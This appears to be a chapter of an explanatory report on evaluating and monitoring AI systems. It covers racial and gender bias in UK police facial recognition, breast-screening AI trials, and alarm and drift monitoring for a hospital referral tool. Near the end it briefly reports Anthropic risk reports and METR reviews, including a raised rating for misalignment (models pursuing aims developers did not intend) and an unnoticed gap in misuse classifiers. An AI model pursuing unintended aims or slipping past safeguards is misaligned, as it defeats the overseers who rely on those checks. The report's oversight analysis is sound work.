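| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
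| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.04% for white people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so its 95% interval is wide, at roughly 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for white women. The rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

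The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to say which threshold forces use. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that person was in the database. In the NPL's results, that happens only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office describes these gaps as a higher risk of wrong results for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

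Police searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well lit, while a shop camera may catch a blurred face from above. The police database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every stored photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in a search of 19 million photographs. The actual figure will differ, partly because the police database, unlike the test database, is not evenly balanced between groups.

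Whom police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The NPL calculated who would be the top-ranked false match, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. White men make up 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the false matches. Asian men make up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false matches, and Black women 1% and 9%. The balanced test database probably exaggerates these differences, but they show that groups who account for few of the searches can receive a disproportionate share of the false matches.

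### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs' council ordered forces to raise the threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

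At 25,000 searches a month, the change would cut the number of searches that return a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. How serious that loss is depends on how many of the 10,500 lost matches were correct. If police pictures behaved like those in the test, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, almost all of them would have been false. Of every 100 searches, 42 would no longer have given a lead, but at most about one would have lost a correct match. However, blurred pictures give lower scores even when the match is correct, so the higher threshold may also have hidden many real suspects.

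Police could find out by checking a sample of the lost leads to see how many pointed to the right person. Without that figure, nobody can assess the complaint that a useful tactic had become much less useful. Officers also have to spend time ruling out false leads.

Other evidence of benefit is thin. Police can cite successes in serious cases, including a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a face search identified him, but these examples don't show how often searches succeed. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reported that Police Scotland made 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and the Metropolitan Police 31,078, but not how many of them found the right person. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) supported its case for face recognition with 173 arrests from a pilot in Croydon, but those came from live cameras that scan passers-by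 for wanted people, a different use with different errors. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026) lists a London scheme that searches for repeat offenders as "untested", eight months after it began.

### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office relies on the two visual checks to protect people from the software's bias. The NPL did not test these checks, and neither its report nor the Home Office's summary gives the share of errors they catch. After the NPL's findings, police reissued their training and guidance.

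At a threshold of 0.80, officers would need to reject 99% of the false matches from searches for Black women to bring their rate of false matches down to the rate for white women before any check. These false matches are hard to spot because the software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect, so the faces it wrongly matches may also be the ones an officer is most likely to mistake for the suspect.

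In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported on what happens in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some acted without enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Staff had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings are enough to deny the checks full credit, though they don't provide an error rate.

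A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a suitable image, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. More searches give police more chances to solve crimes, but also put more innocent people on the lists that officers must check.

### Wrongful arrest and the missing record of it

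Police can release a wrongly arrested person within hours, but by then the person may have spent a night in a cell, lost a job or had to explain the arrest to neighbours. Someone who is only questioned suffers less harm but often never learns that a face search was the reason.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. This is reassuring only if forces reliably record these cases, and campaigners at Big Brother Watch say police don't log their use of the searches, so a person who becomes a suspect may never find out why. In *Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, the blogger rawveg has since described a 26-year-old man's arrest after a mistaken match. One such account is weak evidence of how often wrongful arrests happen, and so is the earlier absence of reports.

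The organisation around the software failed in another way. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) reveals that Britain's data protection regulator first heard of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did, despite regular meetings with the Home Office. The regulator could not act on the bias during those months. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched.

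### The replacement algorithm

Software updates can help. Biometric Update reports that Cognitec's later algorithms improved on the version that British police use, so keeping the old one also has a downside. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm on the same pictures for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest score for the right person was 3,981, so with any threshold between them, the algorithm made no errors in any group. This is much better than the old software's result.

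It does not show that the new algorithm will be unbiased in use. The researchers found the safe range using the same pictures they used to measure the errors. With blurred images and 19 million photographs, some correct matches will score lower and some lookalikes higher, so the gap between their scores may disappear. Police would then have to choose again between missing suspects and accepting false matches.

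Below the safe range, differences between groups returned. At a threshold that gave false matches in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The NPL considers a system equitable if such differences are not statistically significant. It judged this one not significant because its test for the combined ethnic and gender groups gave a p-value of 0.068. The test included only 60 Black women and 82 white women, so even a nearly threefold gap could meet that standard. Ministers' promise of an algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" therefore does not rule out large differences between groups.

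The rules for changing the threshold are also loose. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) for the new algorithm says the recommended setting will be based on the NPL's tests and other evidence, and that the results will be monitored. But it leaves later changes to police as "a matter of operational policy". Police used the same freedom to reverse the safer setting in 2024. A published limit on the false-match rate for each group would prevent another such reversal.

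In December 2025, the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. By November 2026, it expected forces to be able to adopt the new algorithm only from 2027. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes legislation, announced on 4 November, that would create an independent oversight body with enforcement powers. The government wants police technology to undergo independent tests for bias, and in extreme cases courts could stop a force from using it. These are only plans until Parliament passes the law, so they should not count as safeguards yet.

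On the evidence so far, the current system fails a rule like the referral hospital's. At the thresholds police appear to use, the software produces far more false matches for some groups, and nobody has shown that officers remove them or measured how large the benefit is. Police don't have to stop all face searches while they wait for the replacement. They could return to the higher threshold and allow a search below it only for serious crimes, with a written reason and a second operator who doesn't know the first one's answer.

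### Why the cases turn on different questions

A woman who attends screening has both a chance of benefit and a risk of harm. If the trial shows that the AI process leaves women like her no worse off, she has a reason to accept it even though some women will have bad outcomes. The decision depends mostly on the randomised comparison because it tests the whole process against the service she would otherwise get.

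A person the police software wrongly selects gains nothing from that search and never agreed to take part in it. They may benefit from a safer town, but so does everyone else, including groups whose members the software almost never mistakes for a suspect. Even with a better success rate, police would therefore still have to answer the main objection, that most of the false matches fall on a few groups that a higher threshold could spare.

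Defenders of face matching fairly point out that witnesses and officers also misidentify people without software, and that those errors may fall on minorities too. Fewer searches would also mean fewer crimes solved, and many victims belong to the same groups. Weighing these points requires comparing face matching with older police methods, but police have not published how often those methods lead to wrongful arrests.

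Police could test part of this dispute by randomly assigning suitable searches to a high or a low threshold, then counting the correct identifications and the innocent people investigated in each group. The results would show how useful the leads lost at the high threshold were, but people would still have to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to investigate for each crime solved.

Privacy International (2026) argues that before asking that question, the government should ask whether police should use such technologies at all, or whether a less intrusive method would do. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar who supports regulation, says the other common proposals are a ban on face recognition in public spaces or a moratorium. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that a joint letter from digital rights groups in June 2026 listed the protections they consider the minimum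 for any new law. Police leaders see a useful tool that needs better supervision. The inspectorate takes a middle position, as it wants a clearer law and stronger national standards but has not called for the searches to stop.

The disagreement over breast screening is narrower, because both sides accept the trial. Supporters of early adoption point to the shortage of radiologists and the lower number of large and aggressive interval cancers. With AI, 38 interval cancers were over two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 without it, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive rather than as proof of a difference. More cautious doctors can reasonably ask for results from the next screening round before they remove the second reader, since a woman treated for a harmless cancer can't undo the treatment.

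## Monitor the system and reopen the judgement when its basis changes

The hospital approved the referral tool for group A on evidence about one version of the model, one team of nurses and letters from one period. All of these will change, so someone has to keep measuring the figures behind the decision. The hospital should write down in advance which values would make it reconsider the approval, because a manager who has already built the staff rota around the tool will find it easy to explain away a bad quarter.

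### What to measure

The values below assume that the tool has since passed its new test for group B and now sorts both groups' letters.

| Factor | Measure | How often | Alarm | Reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across groups | Urgent patients the tool detects in each group | Every quarter, after six months' follow-up | Fewer than 360 of 400 in group A or 73 of 100 in group B | Below 91.5% in A or 79% in B over a year |
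| Reversibility | Time from a wrong label to its correction, and the permanent share | Monthly for time, yearly for the share | Half of corrections take more than six weeks | Permanent share above 31% in group B |
| Human control | Planted errors that nurses catch in each group | Every 20 weeks | Fewer than 13 of 100 | The same result twice in a row |
| Limits on change | The tool's labels on a fixed set of old letters | Every night | Any label changes without an announced update | A version outside the change limit has sorted patients' letters |
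| Organisational safeguards | Callbacks that nurses make on time, and stop drills | Weekly for calls, twice a year for drills | Fewer than 95% of the calls due | Fewer than 90% for a month, or a failed drill |

The hospital chose some of these values, such as the six weeks and the 95%, and others come from earlier calculations. For example, group B would stop gaining from the tool at a permanent share of 31%. But only about 64 patients a year from that group will end up in the wrong queue, so a measured share of 25% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The time to correction is a less direct measure, but it can reveal a problem sooner.

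The limit of 79% for group B would also sometimes make the hospital reopen the decision unnecessarily. If the tool's true sensitivity stayed at 80%, a year's result would fall below the limit by chance about 29% of the time. The hospital could often check whether sensitivity had really fallen by pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version.

The last row is easy to neglect because a safeguard that has stopped working may produce no visible errors. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the disclosure worsened the company's risk rating for the earlier period as well. A hospital could make the same mistake if it kept counting the callback as a safeguard for a year after the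 nurse who made the calls had left.

### Alarm, suspension and withdrawal

After an alarm, a named person must investigate by a deadline while the tool keeps running. Software can raise an alarm automatically, and any nurse should be able to raise one. A suspension stops the tool for some or all patients while staff sort letters by hand. The manager on duty should be able to order one without asking the manufacturer or a committee. A withdrawal ends the approval, so the tool can return only by going through the whole approval procedure again. Within the hospital, whoever granted the approval decides whether to withdraw it. The manufacturer can also suspend or withdraw the product for all its customers, and a regulator may be able to order it to do so.

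The manager should suspend the tool on suspicion alone if a fault could do permanent harm before anyone finishes investigating. If the tool suddenly marks every letter from one medical practice as "routine", a day of sorting by hand does far less harm than a day of missed cancers. Restarting the tool should require more evidence than stopping it, and the decision should be made by someone who doesn't gain from its return. British police chiefs, for instance, gave up their safer face-matching threshold because the forces using it complained.

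The alarm should also go off before performance becomes bad enough to justify suspending the system. Afdideh and colleagues' AEGIS procedure has a separate alarm for the version in use, and they suggest that the performance floor for this alarm could be higher than the floor for rejecting an update.

### How long a decline can stay hidden

Doctors refer about 100 urgent patients from group B each quarter. If the tool detects 80% of them, the margin of error on a quarter's result is:

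1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.078

That is about 8 percentage points either way. The alarm in the table goes off at 72 detections or fewer. If the tool's sensitivity in group B fell to 70%, the alarm would go off in about 70% of quarters. If sensitivity fell only to 75%, the point at which group B stops gaining, it would go off in about 28%.

A more sensitive alarm would go off too often. Even this one has about a 3% chance of going off in any quarter when nothing has changed, or about 13% over a year and 50% over five years. If this alarm and the hospital's several others each stopped the tool automatically, staff would spend much of their time returning to manual sorting for no reason, and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

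These figures also depend on the hospital knowing about every urgent patient. It learns quickly about those the tool detects, because they see a specialist within weeks, but it learns about those missed by both the tool and the nurses only when they come back. At 70% sensitivity, the tool would miss 30 of 100 urgent patients. Nurses would catch six of them, and the other 24 would join the routine queue. If only 12 of those 24 had returned when the hospital counted, it would know of 88 urgent patients, 70 of whom the tool had detected. It would therefore calculate the tool's sensitivity as about 80%, the same as at approval.

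The hospital avoids this mistake by waiting six months after a quarter's last referral, but the first result then arrives nine months after the decline began. By then, 24 more group B patients than expected would have joined the wrong queue, and about six more would have suffered permanent harm even with the callback. Over a year, the group would suffer 24 permanent harms, compared with 20 under present practice.

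Other signs appear sooner. The hospital can count the letters that the tool marks as urgent in each group every week, and look for changes in their length or layout. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the views of a working group convened by Britain's medicines and devices regulator. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

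- The inputs change. A medical practice adopts a new letter template, for example.
- The outcome changes, either because urgent disease becomes more or less common or because hospitals record it differently.
- The relationship between the two changes, as when new guidelines make a symptom urgent that used to be routine.

A weekly check of the letters can detect the new template at once, but not the new guidelines, which don't change how the letters look. Somebody has to read the guidelines and check whether the tool still marks the right letters as urgent. A drop in performance can come from any of the three, so the hospital needs to find the cause before it asks for retraining.

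Rotalinti and colleagues also describe an evaluation of breast-screening AI in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the rate at which women were recalled, even though nobody had changed the AI model. A screening programme would notice that increase within days. If an update had instead made tumours look harmless to the model, recalls would have fallen, and the programme might have welcomed the lighter workload until the missed cancers appeared.

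Asking doctors to reread a sample of letters is a slow way to measure a change in the tool's miss rate. Of 1,000 randomly chosen letters that the tool has marked as routine, only about two would belong to urgent patients, so reviewers would need to read many thousands. They would also miss some of the difficult letters themselves. Rereading works better for visible faults, such as a summary that leaves out a symptom.

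### What incident reports leave out

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and potentially dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which stores the reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices, covering 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices. The concentration was lower among devices without AI, at about 85%.

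The many devices with no reports may be safe, or their errors may have gone unrecognised. The database can't show which, because it does not record how often people use each device, and a careful manufacturer may file more reports than a careless one. Much basic information is also missing. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Both deaths in the data involved users of the same blood glucose meter, and neither report attributed the death to the device.

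Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Some of the recalled devices therefore had no adverse event report. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety when errors are hard to recognise.

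Gradual decline rarely appears in such reports because each one describes a single event. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five patients with that result should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, and no single patient's case would show it. Differences between groups can be missed in the same way. If the referral tool's sensitivity for group B fell to 70%, it would miss ten more of that group's patients each quarter than before, but each case would look like the 20 already expected.

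Staff may also stop using a poor tool without reporting it, because being unhelpful does not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and that they assess performance in different groups. This would give the regulator information that individual reports can't provide. For a group as small as B, though, the manufacturer would have to combine figures from many hospitals to get a meaningful quarterly result.

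### Monitoring duties in the EU

Afdideh and colleagues write that the FDA usually asks whether a device is as safe and effective as one already proven, while the EU asks whether its balance of risk and benefit remains acceptable. The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life and to update their assessment of that balance. They must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects that could significantly affect the balance. This duty comes closer to catching gradual decline, but it still depends on someone recognising and counting the incidents.

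The EU AI Act places similar duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must have a monitoring plan and collect performance data, including from the organisations that use the system. They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires these reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the device regulation covers other incidents.

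The Act also requires the hospital itself to monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These deadlines do not shorten the wait for missed patients to return, because they start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring after approval. The manufacturer might periodically repeat its original tests, watch for drift and have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs.

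Innolitics argues for this trade. A study before approval measures one version in one population, months before launch, and the manufacturer must pay for it before earning anything from the product. Monitoring covers the patients who use the device and can catch failures that nobody predicted. If the manufacturer reruns the same test every night, for instance, monitoring can also detect changes by an outside supplier. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has promoted the idea since 2024, so it has a stake in the argument, but it is right that approval tests become outdated.

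However, patients bear the risk while the manufacturer collects the evidence. In the group B example, about six more people would suffer permanent harm before the first reliable result. Those patients would not have agreed to take part in a study, and might not know that the tool had sorted their letters. Monitoring also lacks a comparator once a hospital uses the tool for every letter. The hospital can measure how many urgent patients the tool misses, but not how many its staff would have missed, unless they keep sorting some letters without the tool.

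The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. They would be cheap and fast, but an agent built on the same language model as the device might miss the same errors.

How far errors can be undone should largely decide whether the trade is acceptable. A rough estimate of what is at stake is:

extra permanent harms before action = extra uncorrected errors per month × permanent share × months until someone can act

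The result is small if errors show up quickly and people can repair them fully. A tool that drafts appointment letters may get some dates wrong, but staff or patients will usually notice within days, so a hospital could accept more uncertainty at the start. For a tool that looks for early cancer, both the permanent share and the delay are large, and monitoring can't replace a proper test before approval. The hospital could reduce the first term by starting with a few medical practices and expanding only after their patients' results are complete, although a smaller release takes longer to produce evidence.

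A regulator that accepts the trade needs the power to stop a device when monitoring goes badly or never happens. Lenz notes that the proposed post-approval controls may require new legal authority. The FDA's guidance already allows some approvals on such terms, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to grant them.

### When a verdict expires

A judgement can become invalid without any measured decline if the reason for it no longer holds. Developers of the most advanced AI models face this problem every few months, as shown by Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

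In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields.

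Limited capability can justify a verdict of low risk only until a more capable model arrives. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Capabilities may increase with little warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that they "might change suddenly with scale". The report covered models as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

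According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, METR published a fairly light review of that part of the report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its argument but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A hospital that reopens its decision should give whoever checks it the test results as well as the written case.

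The hospital should also record the reason for each part of its verdict and what would make that reason no longer hold. Suppose it accepted the referral tool partly because the software could only choose a queue. If an update lets the tool cancel appointments or reply to family doctors, the hospital has to reopen the decision even if the tool's sensitivity has not changed. It could also have to do so if another manufacturer releases a better tool, a new treatment works at a later stage of disease or the law changes.

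Changes in present practice need more care. The hospital compared the tool with staff who missed 20% of urgent referrals, and if better training cut that figure to 16%, group B would no longer gain from the tool. The hospital can measure the staff's current miss rate using the letters that nurses still sort without AI to keep up their skills. But if those skills fade and the nurses start missing 26%, the tool will look better even though it detects no more urgent patients than before. The hospital should therefore keep the original 20% as the minimum standard and tighten it if staff improve, but never relax it because staff have lost skill through relying on the tool.
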